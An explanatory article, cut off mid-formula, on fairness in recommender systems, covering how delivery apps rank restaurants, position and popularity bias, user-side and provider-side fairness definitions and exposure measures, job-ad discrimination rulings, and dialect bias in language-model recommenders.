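# Fairness to users and to items in recommender systems, and what users object to in pricing and promotion

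## Recommender systems and the parties they can treat unfairly

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicted interest. Shops use these systems to fill their front pages, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and job boards to match vacancies with applicants. People look mostly at the top of a list, so its order matters both to the users who pick from it and to the businesses that compete for a place on it. Over the past decade, a field of research has developed on whether these systems treat both sides fairly.

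Food delivery is a convenient example because every part of the system is easy to see. Thousands of restaurants may have signed up to a delivery app, but a diner who opens it can see only four or five on the phone screen at once.

### How the list comes about

Candidate selection removes most of the restaurants at the start. On Uber Eats, this step can filter by location so that, as Uber explains, diners don't get suggestions from outside the delivery range. Candidates should also have some relation to the diner's tastes. Uber says that hundreds or thousands of candidates remain.

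The system then scores each item. In *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) write this score as ŝ(u, i), an estimate of how much user u prefers item i. The highest-scoring items form the list. On Uber Eats, the main score is the probability that a diner will order from a restaurant if it appears on the screen.

The estimate is based on past behaviour. *Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace* (Wang, Tao and Zhang, 2024) describes a model built for Uber Eats that uses about 200 facts, including how recently and how often the diner ordered, how much the diner spent, and the hour, day and place. The model also uses what similar diners ordered, a technique called collaborative filtering. A newer version, described in *Next-Gen Restaurant Recommendation with Generative Modeling and Real-Time Features* (Chen, Chen and Patel, 2026), processes the diner's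 clicks and orders in sequence, with a delay of a few seconds, and scores a whole list of restaurants in one pass. At iFood, the largest delivery platform in Latin America, engineers keep a separate profile of each customer for each mealtime, because people who eat pizza at dinner do not necessarily eat it at breakfast (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025, *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood*).

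None of this measures whether diners enjoyed the food. Wang, Tao and Zhang considered using survey answers about satisfaction but left them out because clean satisfaction data is hard to get. Their system instead predicts whether the diner will order again within 28 days. Researchers use the word "relevance" for how well an item suits a user, but in practice they predict it from behaviour, so anything that distorts the behaviour also distorts the prediction.

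The system ranks the candidates by score. The score can mix several predictions. In the Uber Eats system, it combines the chance of an order, the chance of a return visit, the size of the bill and a bonus for restaurants the company knows little about.

A list sorted in this way may still be a poor list. Uber (2018) describes a customer who has only ever ordered ramen and therefore gets a screen full of ramen shops. A final step called re-ranking deals with this by reordering the predicted favourites to meet a further aim, such as variety, sales or fairness. Restaurants on one screen also affect each other's chances of being chosen, and a model that scores them one at a time misses that. *You Only Evaluate Once* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, therefore presents a method that scores complete lists. Eight restaurants can be ordered in 40,320 ways,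 so most of the engineering goes into making the comparison fast enough. Fairness methods often work at this stage too. A platform can then leave its trained prediction model unchanged, as Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis note in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*.

The platform adds sponsored items last. A paid placement is a position that a provider obtains or improves by paying the platform. Meituan keeps advertisements and ordinary ("organic") results in two separate sequences and then blends them, a step that *Cross DQN* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The simple method is to reserve a fixed slot for advertisements. In the Meituan retail-delivery feed described in *Deep Automated Mechanism Design for Integrating Ad Auction and Allocation in Feed* (2024), each request returned one advertisement and three organic items, and the fixed-slot method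 put the advertisement second. The alternative is to vary the number and position of advertisements by user, so that a diner who tends to respond to them sees more of them, in more conspicuous slots.

Payment can also affect the ordinary results. At Just Eat, a European delivery company, sponsorship raises a restaurant's organic position, but only by an amount that depends on its original position. Labels for paid entries also vary, and Just Eat's competitor Deliveroo uses "sponsored" or "paid placement from our Partners", according to its *Other Policies*.

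### Who gains and who loses from the order

Four parties have something at stake. The users are the diners, who save time and eat better when the list suits them. The providers are the restaurants, or more generally whoever supplies a recommended item. They want exposure, the attention an item receives from being shown, because without it they get no orders. The items are the restaurants on the front page or the dishes further in. Researchers sometimes treat items as a separate party because a provider's exposure may be very uneven across its catalogue. For example, a restaurant with sixty dishes can appear on every screen and sell only two of them.

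The platform runs the list and earns a commission on each order as well as fees from advertisers. As Liao and colleagues explain, showing more advertisements brings in more advertising money but reduces commission, because users find advertisements less engaging than organic results. Platforms therefore usually cap the number of advertisements. This protects the diner to some degree, but platforms set the cap based on their own revenue.

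Food delivery also involves couriers, whose income depends on where the orders are. If every diner in a district saw the same restaurant at the top, its kitchen would fall behind and there might not be enough couriers nearby to carry the food. Concentrating orders this heavily can therefore hurt the diners whom the recommendations were meant to please.

Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, draw a formal line between a list that serves the user alone and one that serves several parties. Let R be the record of past interactions, r(u, i) the preference of user u for item i within that record, and f(u, i, R) the score that decides the ranking. In a system built only for the user, the score should preserve the user's own order of preference:

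if r(u, i) ≥ r(u, j), then f(u, i, R) ≥ f(u, j, R).

When a platform also gives weight to providers or to its own revenue, it may no longer rank items purely by what it predicts the user will like. For example, it may place a new noodle shop above a diner's old favourite because it wants to keep new restaurants. That alone does not make the ranking unfair, since platforms sometimes depart from the user's order to be fair to someone else.

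### Position, and how popularity feeds on itself

Position bias is the tendency of users to choose items near the top of a list whatever their relevance. Uber (2023) explains it with a step that usage records leave out. Between the moment a restaurant appears on the screen and the moment of an order, the diner has to look at the entry and consider it. For a restaurant in position k,

P(order when shown at k) = P(diner looks at k) × P(order once the diner looks).

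Only the second factor depends on how well the restaurant suits the diner. The first falls as diners scroll, partly because their attention fades and partly because those who have already found a restaurant stop looking.

Suppose two noodle shops are equally appealing, and a diner who looks at either one has a one-in-ten chance of ordering. If eight diners in ten look at the first entry in the list and two in ten look at the tenth, the shop in first place will get orders from 8 percent of its appearances and the shop in tenth place from 2 percent. A model trained on those records without correcting for position will rate the first shop four times as relevant as the second. It will then rank that shop first again the next day, and the new records will seem to confirm the ranking. To separate the effect of position from that of relevance, Uber's engineers shuffled the order of restaurants at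 random for a small share of traffic, which made average relevance the same at every position. Restaurants near the top still got more orders.

Popularity works in a similar way. Popular items generate more data, so the model can estimate their relevance more accurately, which reinforces their visibility, according to Shafiloo and colleagues. A few popular items receive most of the attention, while the many others, called the long tail, each receive little. A new restaurant is worst off because it has no history. Uber found in its early years that even well-known restaurants got fewer orders than expected when they were new to the app.

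Platforms can interrupt the loop by using some recommendations to gather information. Wang, Tao and Zhang's system gives little-known restaurants a bonus that shrinks as evidence makes the estimate more certain. It counts only evidence from the last 120 days, so a restaurant that is no longer recommended gets another chance later. iFood makes 0.5 percent of its recommendations of themed collections at random and trains its model on the results.

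Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as unfairness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, distinguish bias, a statistical gap between what a model learns and the real world, from fairness, which concerns how a system ought to behave. They list position bias among the biases that have little to do with fairness. Pitoura and colleagues, by contrast, make it central to fair ranking, because treating similar items similarly has to mean giving them similar visibility. The second view seems better for a marketplace. Nobody is at fault for people's habit of reading from the top, but it turns a trivial difference in score into a large difference in income, and the platform decides the order.

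### Two senses of fairness

Inter-user fairness, also called consumer-side fairness, means that the system treats users or groups of users equally. Inter-item fairness, also called provider-side fairness, means that it treats items or their providers equally, usually by giving equal exposure for equal quality.

The split goes back to a short workshop paper, *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017). In existing research on fairness in machine learning, a typical problem was removing racial bias from a hiring decision. Burke argued that recommendation is different because the best item for one user may be the wrong one for another, so identical treatment cannot be the goal. He also argued that a recommendation often leads to a transaction, which has more than one party. He therefore sorted systems by whether they raise questions of fairness to consumers (C-fairness), providers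 (P-fairness) or both (CP-fairness).

For consumers, Burke imagined a job site that must show men and women with similar qualifications jobs of similar rank and salary, even if men click more optimistically on the well-paid ones. Burke's example for providers was Kiva, where people make small interest-free loans to entrepreneurs in poor countries. The lenders are in effect donors, so fairness concerns only how the money is distributed among those who need it. In rental housing, fairness matters for both sides, because both tenants and landlords may belong to minorities that suffer discrimination. Burke's consumer side covered only protected classes, which are groups that law or policy shields from discrimination. Later researchers have widened it to include other groups, such as occasional users, who may get worse recommendations than regular users because the system has less data on them.

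Fairness to users and fairness to items can each be defined for groups or for individuals. Group fairness compares averages, such as whether new restaurants as a class get as much exposure as established ones of the same quality. Individual fairness usually means that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Both require decisions that no algorithm can make. For group fairness, someone has to choose which groups count, and a system that is fair to women and to older people may still be unfair to older women. For individual fairness, someone has to decide what makes two restaurants similar. Cuisine, price and rating are obvious criteria, but a restaurant's rating may partly depend on its past exposure.

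A recommender can also be fair to a group of providers but unfair to individual providers within it. Suppose forty new restaurants join the app and the platform reserves one place on every list for a newcomer, but always gives it to the same one. The group gets its share, but thirty-nine restaurants get nothing. Burke recognized this problem, and also that providers have to wait for a suitable user. A vegan café gets its chance only when someone who eats vegan food opens the app, which may not be often. Burke proposed an auction with artificial money. If there are p providers in the protected group, q others and a total budget B, each protected provider receives B/(2p) and each of the others B/(2q), and they all bid to appear. Both groups then have equal purchasing power, and the limit on each provider's budget spreads the opportunities within each group.

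### What the app shows and what it charges

Everything so far concerns the fairness of recommendations, meaning what the app shows to whom. The fairness of a transaction is a separate question about what the platform charges and who paid for the slot. Suppose two neighbours see the same restaurants in the same order, but one pays two euros more for the same delivery. The neighbour who paid more would probably still object, even though the recommendations were equal. Or suppose one of two equally good noodle shops ranks higher because it bought the position. A measure of exposure will capture the gap between the shops but not the payment, which is what a diner or a rival might object to.

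Research has mostly studied the recommendation rather than the transaction, partly because the first recommender systems didn't handle transactions. Abdollahpouri and colleagues recount that these systems dealt in things without a price, such as newsgroup posts, or suggested music, films and restaurants without taking part in the sale. Later research has largely kept this focus. Wang, Ma and colleagues, who reviewed more than sixty papers, describe a recommender as allocating information to users and exposure to items, a description that leaves out money. When researchers do consider prices, they tend to treat them as a property of the item, as in the comparisons between the exposure of expensive and cheap items that Shafiloo and colleagues mention.

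Some researchers have considered commercial motives. In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) give an example of possible unfairness in which a shop mainly promotes whatever earns it the most. They add that the objection may really be to deception, since customers believe that the suggestions fit their needs. If so, distributing exposure more fairly would not resolve the complaint.

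## Fairness between users: definitions and measures

A recommender system can treat users equally in at least three senses, and satisfying one does not always satisfy the others. It can give every group recommendations of equal quality, so that the lists suit women as well as men, or new customers as well as existing ones. It can make recommendations that do not depend on a protected trait such as sex, race or age. Or it can be counterfactually fair, meaning that a user would have received the same list if the trait had been different.

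Inter-user fairness usually means that users receive recommendations of equal quality, as Rampisela notes in the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025). Under this definition, two groups may see entirely different items, provided the items suit both groups equally well.

Independence from a trait does concern the content. In its simplest form, statistical parity, it requires that

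P(item shown | woman) = P(item shown | man).

Deleting the trait from the data does not achieve this, because other attributes can carry the same information, as Vassøy and Langseth explain in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023). Recommender systems learn from clicks and purchases, which may reveal a user's sex even if no field records it. Vassøy and Langseth also describe a milder condition, equal opportunity, which considers only the items that suit the user:

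P(item shown | item suits the user, woman) = P(item shown | item suits the user, man).

This allows the lists to differ where tastes differ, so it is closer to equal quality.

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, write Z for the sensitive traits, X for the facts about a user that do not causally depend on those traits, and L for the list. A system is fair if, for every user, every list and every alternative value z′ of the traits,

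P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z).

The left side is the chance that the user gets a certain list in the real world. The right side is the chance that the same user would have got it with the other trait. Li and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where the decision about a student should stay the same if the student's sex were reversed and everything that does not depend on sex, such as grades and recommendation letters, were unchanged. They consider this more reasonable than forcing equal admission rates, since men and women may prefer different subjects.

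One method lets each user choose which traits should not affect their recommendations, because one person may object to recommendations based on sex and another to those based on age. One component learns to predict the chosen trait from the system's numerical profile of the user. Meanwhile, the main model learns profiles that make the trait hard to predict but are still useful for recommending.

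### Job adverts as a test case

Suppose a job site has 100 female and 100 male users and advertises two jobs, one for a car mechanic and one for a nursery teacher. It shows the mechanic's job to 80 men and 20 women, and the teacher's job to the other 20 men and 80 women. Among both men and women, one in ten applies for the job they are shown. Measured by application rate, the recommendations are equally good for both sexes. They still depend on sex, because a man is four times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic's job.

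Whether the site is counterfactually fair depends on how it chose. If it used only a mechanic's certificate, which 80 of the men and 20 of the women hold, it passes, because changing a user's sex while leaving the certificate alone would not change the site's choice. If it used sex itself, it fails. But even the pass assumes that holding a certificate does not depend on sex, and no formula can settle whether that is true. For anyone who thinks that schools steer girls away from the training, changing a user's sex would also change the certificate, and the same site would fail.

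A site can also satisfy parity while being unfair to every individual. Suppose half of the men and half of the women hold the certificate, and the site shows the mechanic's job to men who have it and to women who don't. Half of each sex then sees the job, but every user would have seen the other job if their sex had been different.

Regulators have considered these definitions in cases about Facebook's job adverts. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a Dutch lawyer recalls that the campaign group Global Witness paid to run real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook still showed them selectively by sex. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women. It held that Facebook's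 owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In October 2025 a French watchdog ruled that the system discriminates indirectly by sex, and Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

US law allows platforms to show job adverts to people on the basis of their qualifications, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that controls for qualifications. They ran pairs of adverts at the same time for jobs that require similar qualifications but attract different workforces. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. A shortage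 of qualified women, or of women online that day, would affect both adverts alike. Any difference in the sex ratio of the two audiences must therefore have another cause, such as a system that learns from past responses which adverts each sex tends to click on. They found a statistically significant difference by sex on Facebook but none on LinkedIn.

This is good evidence that Facebook's choices depended on sex for reasons other than qualifications. It does not show that either sex found the adverts less useful. A platform that checked only whether men and women clicked equally often might have found no problem.

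### Measuring the gap in quality

Researchers need a score for each user's list to compare quality. A common one is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when the items a user wanted are near the top. A wanted item in position k earns 1/log₂(k + 1) points, or 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Dividing the total by the best total possible for that user gives a score between 0 and 1.

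Let M(u) be the score of user u. For two groups A and B, the gap is

| average of M(u) over A − average of M(u) over B |.

The alternative is to look at whoever does worst:

worst-off score = the minimum of M over all users, or the lowest group average.

A platform that follows the second standard picks the system with the highest minimum. Wang and colleagues list this standard as Rawlsian maximin fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging inequalities by how they affect the worst-off. Only three papers in their survey use it, and none applies it to users alone.

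An app shows three restaurants to each of two regular diners and four occasional ones. Each diner wants one particular restaurant. One regular finds it in first place and the other in second, so their average score is (1 + 0.63)/2 = 0.82. Among the occasional diners, one finds it in first place, two in third and one not at all, so their average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The gap between the two groups is 0.32.

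The platform could now either push both regulars' restaurants down to third place or find the missing restaurant for the unlucky occasional diner and put it third.

| | Regulars | Occasional diners | Gap | Worst-off user | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Regulars' lists made worse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Missing restaurant added | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

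The gap is smallest after the change that helps nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. The worst-off score does not favor such a change. But among millions of users somebody will always score 0, so in practice the lowest group average is more informative than the lowest individual score.

### Active and inactive shoppers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), largely the same team that defined counterfactually fair recommendation, carried out a well-known study of the gap. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, they used Amazon reviews of beauty products, groceries and health products from 1996 to 2014. They labelled the most active 5 percent of shoppers as advantaged and the rest as disadvantaged, then tested four recommendation models on held-back purchases. Each model had to rank the products a shopper had bought among 100 random ones, which is much easier than searching a whole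 catalogue.

All four models gave much better recommendations to active shoppers, who supply more data per person, than to other shoppers. On groceries, the neural-network model NeuMF scored 68.34 for active shoppers and 36.13 for the rest (NDCG for the top ten recommendations, multiplied by 100).

Li and colleagues then added a re-ranking step that picks ten items from each shopper's longer list to maximise the predicted preference scores while keeping the gap between the groups within a set limit. With NeuMF on groceries, the gap fell from 32.21 to 10.85 and the overall score rose from 38.86 to 40.09. They conclude that their method improves both fairness and quality.

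About six-sevenths of the narrowing came from worse recommendations for active shoppers, whose score fell from 68.34 to 50.02. The other shoppers' score rose only from 36.13 to 39.17. The pattern was stronger when Li and colleagues grouped shoppers by their most expensive purchase. The advantaged group's score fell from 51.48 to 38.79, slightly below that of the other shoppers, whose score rose by less than one point.

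The less active shoppers are the great majority, so more people gained than lost. This does not justify the active shoppers' losses, because one shopper's list takes nothing away from another's. Without the limit on the gap between the two groups, the shop could keep the improved lists for the less active shoppers and leave the active shoppers' lists alone. The published averages imply that active shoppers were about 8.5 percent of those tested, so this would have raised the overall score to about 41.6, which is better than the "fair" result.

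Even the improvement for less active shoppers may be hard to reproduce in a real shop, because the limit applies to the actual quality of the lists. That quality depends on what shoppers turn out to want, which a shop would have to estimate in advance.

Researchers also disagree about whether such differences are unfair. Vassøy and Langseth left studies that compare users by activity out of their survey, because other fields already deal with new users and people who leave little data. A new user will get less accurate recommendations than a customer of ten years, and few people would call that discrimination. The case against calling this unfair is weaker if people are inactive because the recommendations never suited them, or if the inactive users mostly belong to one sex or age group. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which women and older people got less accurate film and music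 recommendations. Explaining a gap between protected groups is more urgent than explaining one between frequent and occasional shoppers.

### Groups that want different things

A gap in ranking quality does not show in which direction the system is wrong. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, considered a system that recommends university courses. Women had earned only 18 percent of computer science degrees in 2010, so most ratings of computing courses came from men. A model trained on such data may underestimate how much women would like the courses. Yao and Huang therefore proposed a measure called value unfairness:

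U = (1/n) Σⱼ | (E_A[y]ⱼ − E_A[r]ⱼ) − (E_B[y]ⱼ − E_B[r]ⱼ) |.

n is the number of items, y is a predicted rating and r is a real one. E_A is the average for item j over members of the disadvantaged group who rated it, and E_B is the same average for the advantaged group. Each pair of round brackets contains a group's average error, which is negative if the predictions are too low.

Suppose women give a computing course 4 points on average and men give it 3, but the model predicts 3.5 for both. The error is −0.5 for women and +0.5 for men, so value unfairness for this course is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1. The system will recommend the course too rarely to women and too often to men.

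The model would pass a parity test here because its average prediction is the same for both sexes, but the averages match only because the model misses a real difference in taste. Yao and Huang conclude that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the trait, and that enforcing it in other cases may seriously damage the recommendations.

That seems right for films and restaurants. Jobs and courses are harder cases, because the recorded tastes may result from earlier discouragement. Yao and Huang assume that students' ratings reflect their true preferences and that the bias lies in which ratings exist. If girls have learned to think of computing as a subject for boys, they may give it honest low ratings. A model could predict those ratings perfectly, with value unfairness of zero, and keep recommending other courses to women. Parity is a crude remedy, but it would at least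 show them the computing courses.

Yao and Huang offer three variants of their measure:

- Absolute unfairness compares the size of the errors and ignores their direction. In the example it is zero.
- Underestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too low. It matters when missing a good option is costly, as it is for a talented student who never hears about a course.
- Overestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too high. It matters when each unsuitable suggestion wastes a lot of the user's time.

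Under their formulas, absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness, because the difference between the absolute values of two numbers never exceeds the difference between the numbers themselves. Yet they write that absolute unfairness can be high while value unfairness is low, for instance if predictions for women are off by two points in either direction and predictions for men by less than one. If errors in both directions cancel out within a group, they affect neither measure. Rampisela is concerned with problems of this kind, and found that researchers often propose fairness measures and keep using them without examining their limits. Even the best and worst possible scores may be unclear.

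### Rare tastes and little data

Yao and Huang also simulated how the errors arise, with 400 students and 300 courses. They varied the share of each kind of student and how likely each kind was to rate each kind of course. In one case, women who enjoy science were a tenth of the students and women who don't were four-tenths. Unequal shares and uneven rating each made the predictions less fair, and the two together were worse still, even though every simulated rating was honest. Uneven rating can also sustain itself, as popularity does, because women who rarely see science courses will rarely rate them. Adding a fairness measure to the model's training objective as a penalty reduced the form of unfairness it measured, with little loss of accuracy, but improving one measure could make another worse.

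A recommender can satisfy both parity and counterfactual fairness and still serve some users badly. For example, a delivery app might have a few dozen users who would love Georgian food. The app has little data about that food and shows them the same pizzerias as everyone else. It satisfies parity because its lists don't depend on any trait, and it is counterfactually fair because changing a user's nationality wouldn't change their list.

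Equal quality is the right standard here, but the data may be too poor to apply it. Diners who never see a Georgian restaurant will order pizza, and the app will record the pizza as a success. NDCG calculated from those orders could be as high for them as for people who really wanted pizza. Value unfairness has a more basic problem, because it averages over the group members who rated an item and divides by zero if none of them did. Rampisela lists division by zero among the known defects of fairness measures, and here it affects the people the measure should protect.

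Comparing men with women would not reveal the problem either, since diners with unusual tastes do badly in both groups. Comparing individuals would help, and Rampisela's thesis includes a measure that compares users in pairs, accounting for how similar they are and how differently the system serves them. But if the app judges similarity by past orders, the Georgian-food lovers will look just like the people who wanted pizza. Asking users what they like, or occasionally showing them something unfamiliar, may help them more than a better formula.

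### When a language model makes the recommendations

A large language model can recommend items to a user whose clicks it has never seen, because it uses its training text, its instructions and the wording of the user's request. This partly solves the problem of missing data, but stereotypes in the training text can affect the recommendations. Users may state their sex or age, and a name, occupation or writing style may also imply such traits, as Ma, Chen and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026).

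Researchers usually test for this by changing one detail of a request, such as "woman" to "man", and comparing the two lists. For example, they may divide the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Ma and colleagues cite 2025 research in which fairness varied with the user's stated profile, and a 2026 study suggesting that such disparities persist in other languages. They also cite a 2024 study that found bias when requests only hinted at a trait. They do not combine the results for sex or age into one figure, because the studies' models, prompts and tasks differ so much that a direct comparison could mislead.

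Some of the published differences may be noise, because a language model can give two different answers to the same request and many studies ran each test only once. To show that sex matters, a study needs to find that the lists for a man and a woman differ more than two lists for the same man do.

A list of recommendations can change without becoming worse for the user, so Ma and colleagues distinguish tests of whether the list changes from tests of whether the user is worse off. The second kind is more informative, but researchers must then know or guess what each user wanted.

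Swapping one word is also a narrower test than counterfactual fairness. In the definition by Li and colleagues, anything that depends on sex may change along with it. A swapped prompt changes only the stated sex, not the hobbies or phrasing from which a model might infer it. A model that ignores the word "woman" could therefore pass the test and still treat women differently.

Dialect is a good test of implied traits because the user states nothing about themselves. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 restaurant requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. Each time, the model chose 20 restaurants from a new random list of 100 American and 100 Indian restaurants, identified only by name. The researchers repeated this with 20 random seeds.

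Meta's Llama-3.1-70B chose on average 5.9 more Indian restaurants for requests that mixed Hindi and English than for requests in American English, and 3.78 more for requests in Indian English. The differences were 2.54 and 2.09 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral's small-3.1 chose 3.08 more for Indian English, but not significantly more or fewer for the Hindi-English mixture. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no significant differences between dialects. The effect is therefore not inevitable, but it is unclear how common it is, because only a handful of models were tested and none is among today's strongest.

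These lists clearly depended on dialect, but it is unknown whether they were worse, because no real diners said what they wanted. Someone who mixes Hindi and English may be more likely to want Indian food, or may eat it at home every day and want something else. The requests also did not always match exactly in meaning. In one example, the American version is a request for a good place to eat, and the mixed version is a question about where to find tasty food.

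In the same experiment with Walmart products, Llama-3.1-70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products, and fewer beauty and personal care products, to people who mixed Hindi and English than to people who wrote American English. These differences are harder to explain by taste, because there is no obvious reason why mixing two languages should affect someone's need for sports equipment.

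None of these measures includes price. NDCG depends on where the wanted items appear, value unfairness on predicted and actual ratings, and parity and counterfactual fairness on which items a user sees. The study of Amazon shoppers used prices only to group people by how much they had spent. The two neighbours who see the same restaurants but pay different delivery fees therefore receive equal treatment by all of these measures.

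## Fairness between items and their providers: definitions and measures

Inter-item fairness concerns how a platform divides its users' attention among the items it could show. One restaurant can move up the screen only if another moves down, so researchers measure this kind of fairness by how much exposure each item gets, not by how good the recommendation lists are.

### Exposure as a number

The usual method gives each position a weight that shrinks with distance from the top. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the same discount as NDCG:

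v(k) = 1 / log₂(k + 1).

By sixth place, the weight has fallen from 1 to 0.36. A platform need not show everyone the same order, so an item's exposure is an average over the positions it may occupy:

Exposure(i) = Σₖ P(i, k) × v(k),

where P(i, k) is the chance that item i appears in position k.

Suppose two noodle shops have relevance of 0.80 and 0.79, meaning that 80 and 79 percent of diners would find them suitable. If the app always puts the more relevant shop first, their exposures are 1 and 0.63, so a gap of about 1 percent in relevance becomes a gap of 37 percent in exposure. If the app alternates the two shops, each gets an exposure of (1 + 0.63)/2 = 0.82. Hardly any diner would notice, although bigger rearrangements do give users less relevant results.

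Singh and Joachims give a similar example with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. They write that the women get 30 percent less exposure, but by their formula average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45 percent less. They add that the small difference in relevance might come from 3 percent of employers being prejudiced.

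The logarithmic discount is only a convention. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) takes its weights from models of how people read search results. In one model, a user moves on to the next entry with a fixed probability γ, so position k has a weight of γᵏ⁻¹. Second place then has half the weight of first if γ is 0.5, but nine-tenths if γ is 0.9, so the same list can look very unfair or almost fair depending on how patient its readers are. In another model, users also tend to stop once they find something suitable, so a restaurant's exposure depends on how good the restaurants above it are.

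Position alone may not predict attention either. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research in which visually striking entries drew more attention than expected from their position. On a delivery app, a bright photo or a discount badge might have the same effect. Platforms can estimate the real attention weights by experiment, as Uber did when it shuffled restaurants at random. None of these formulas distinguishes exposure due to relevance from exposure that a restaurant bought or that a platform gave to its own products.

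### Rival standards

The simplest standard is **equal exposure**:

Exposure(i) = Exposure(j) for all items i and j.

Singh and Joachims apply this standard to group averages and call it demographic parity. Its advantage is that nobody has to estimate quality. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, recommend it when a platform suspects that its ranking is biased but can't confidently correct the bias, or when there is no query to be relevant to, as in a list of election candidates. But the standard ignores quality completely. If the relevance of the three women in the job example fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still require the same lists, and about half the applicants on them would be unsuitable.

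**Exposure in proportion to merit** avoids this. For two groups, or two single items, A and B, it requires that

Exposure(A) / Merit(A) = Exposure(B) / Merit(B),

where merit is average relevance. In the job example, the men's ratio is 1.75 times the women's if the site sorts by relevance.

Singh and Joachims explain how to produce lists that satisfy the condition. The platform sets up a table of the probabilities P(i, k), in which every row and column adds up to 1 because each item needs one position and each position holds one item. It then finds the probabilities that are most useful to users while satisfying the fairness equation. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The platform then splits the table into ordinary rankings, each with a weight, and draws one for each user according to those weights. For the noodle shops, the better one comes first on 51 percent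 of lists and the other on 49 percent. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that people don't see a new order every time they repeat a search.

They also consider making clicks, instead of exposure, proportional to merit. In their model, an item's clicks equal its exposure times its relevance. For single items, dividing clicks by relevance leaves only exposure, so the condition again requires equal exposure for every item, regardless of relevance.

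Biega and colleagues allow **attention to even out over many lists**. Let Aᵢ be the total attention that item i has received so far and Rᵢ its total relevance, both scaled so that they can be compared. The ratio Aᵢ/Rᵢ should be the same for all items, and the departure from this is

unfairness = Σᵢ | Aᵢ − Rᵢ |.

If attention and relevance each add up to 1 per list, unfairness is 0.22 after one list with the better noodle shop on top, and 0.013 after a second list in the opposite order. The method reorders each new list to reduce the accumulated unfairness, within a limit on how much worse the list may become.

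Unlike the previous standard, this one can be met by showing users the less relevant item first. Suppose a steakhouse has a relevance of 0.9 for a meat eater and 0.1 for a vegan, and a vegan café has the opposite scores. Each has a total relevance of 1. If the app shows the café first to the meat eater and the steakhouse first to the vegan, both restaurants get equal attention and unfairness is zero, even though each diner sees the less relevant restaurant first. Only the limit on quality prevents this. Diaz and colleagues raise the same objection, and therefore measure exposure separately for each information need.

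Their own standard is **equal expected exposure**. For a given need, no item should expect more or less exposure than any other item of the same relevance. If m items are equally relevant, each should get the average weight of the top m positions:

target = (1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) / m = (1 − γᵐ) / (m(1 − γ)).

For two equally good restaurants and γ = 0.5, the target is 0.75 each. Any fixed list gives one of them 1 and the other 0.5, so a system has to vary the order to satisfy the standard. Diaz and colleagues measure the failure as the sum of squared differences between actual exposure εᵢ and target exposure εᵢ*, which they split up:

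Σ(εᵢ − εᵢ*)² = Σεᵢ² − 2Σεᵢεᵢ* + constant.

The sum Σεᵢ² is large when a few items get most of the exposure, and Σεᵢεᵢ* is large when exposure goes to relevant items. Always showing the same list of the best items does well on relevance but concentrates exposure as much as possible, while shuffling the whole catalogue spreads exposure evenly but does poorly on relevance. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends these measures to recommender systems, using tables of the expected exposure, the target exposure and the exposure under random shuffling for every pair of user and item.

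The ideal system of Diaz and colleagues always ranks items in a higher grade of relevance above items in a lower one. A restaurant just below the boundary between two grades therefore never appears above one just over it. Proportionality is meant to prevent this kind of winner-takes-all outcome, but a proportional system sometimes puts the worse restaurant first, which Diaz and colleagues would not allow.

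A **guaranteed minimum** works differently, because it only protects items from neglect. In the version that Rampisela examines, n items share the places on the lists of m users, with k places per list, and each item should appear at least

⌊km / n⌋ times,

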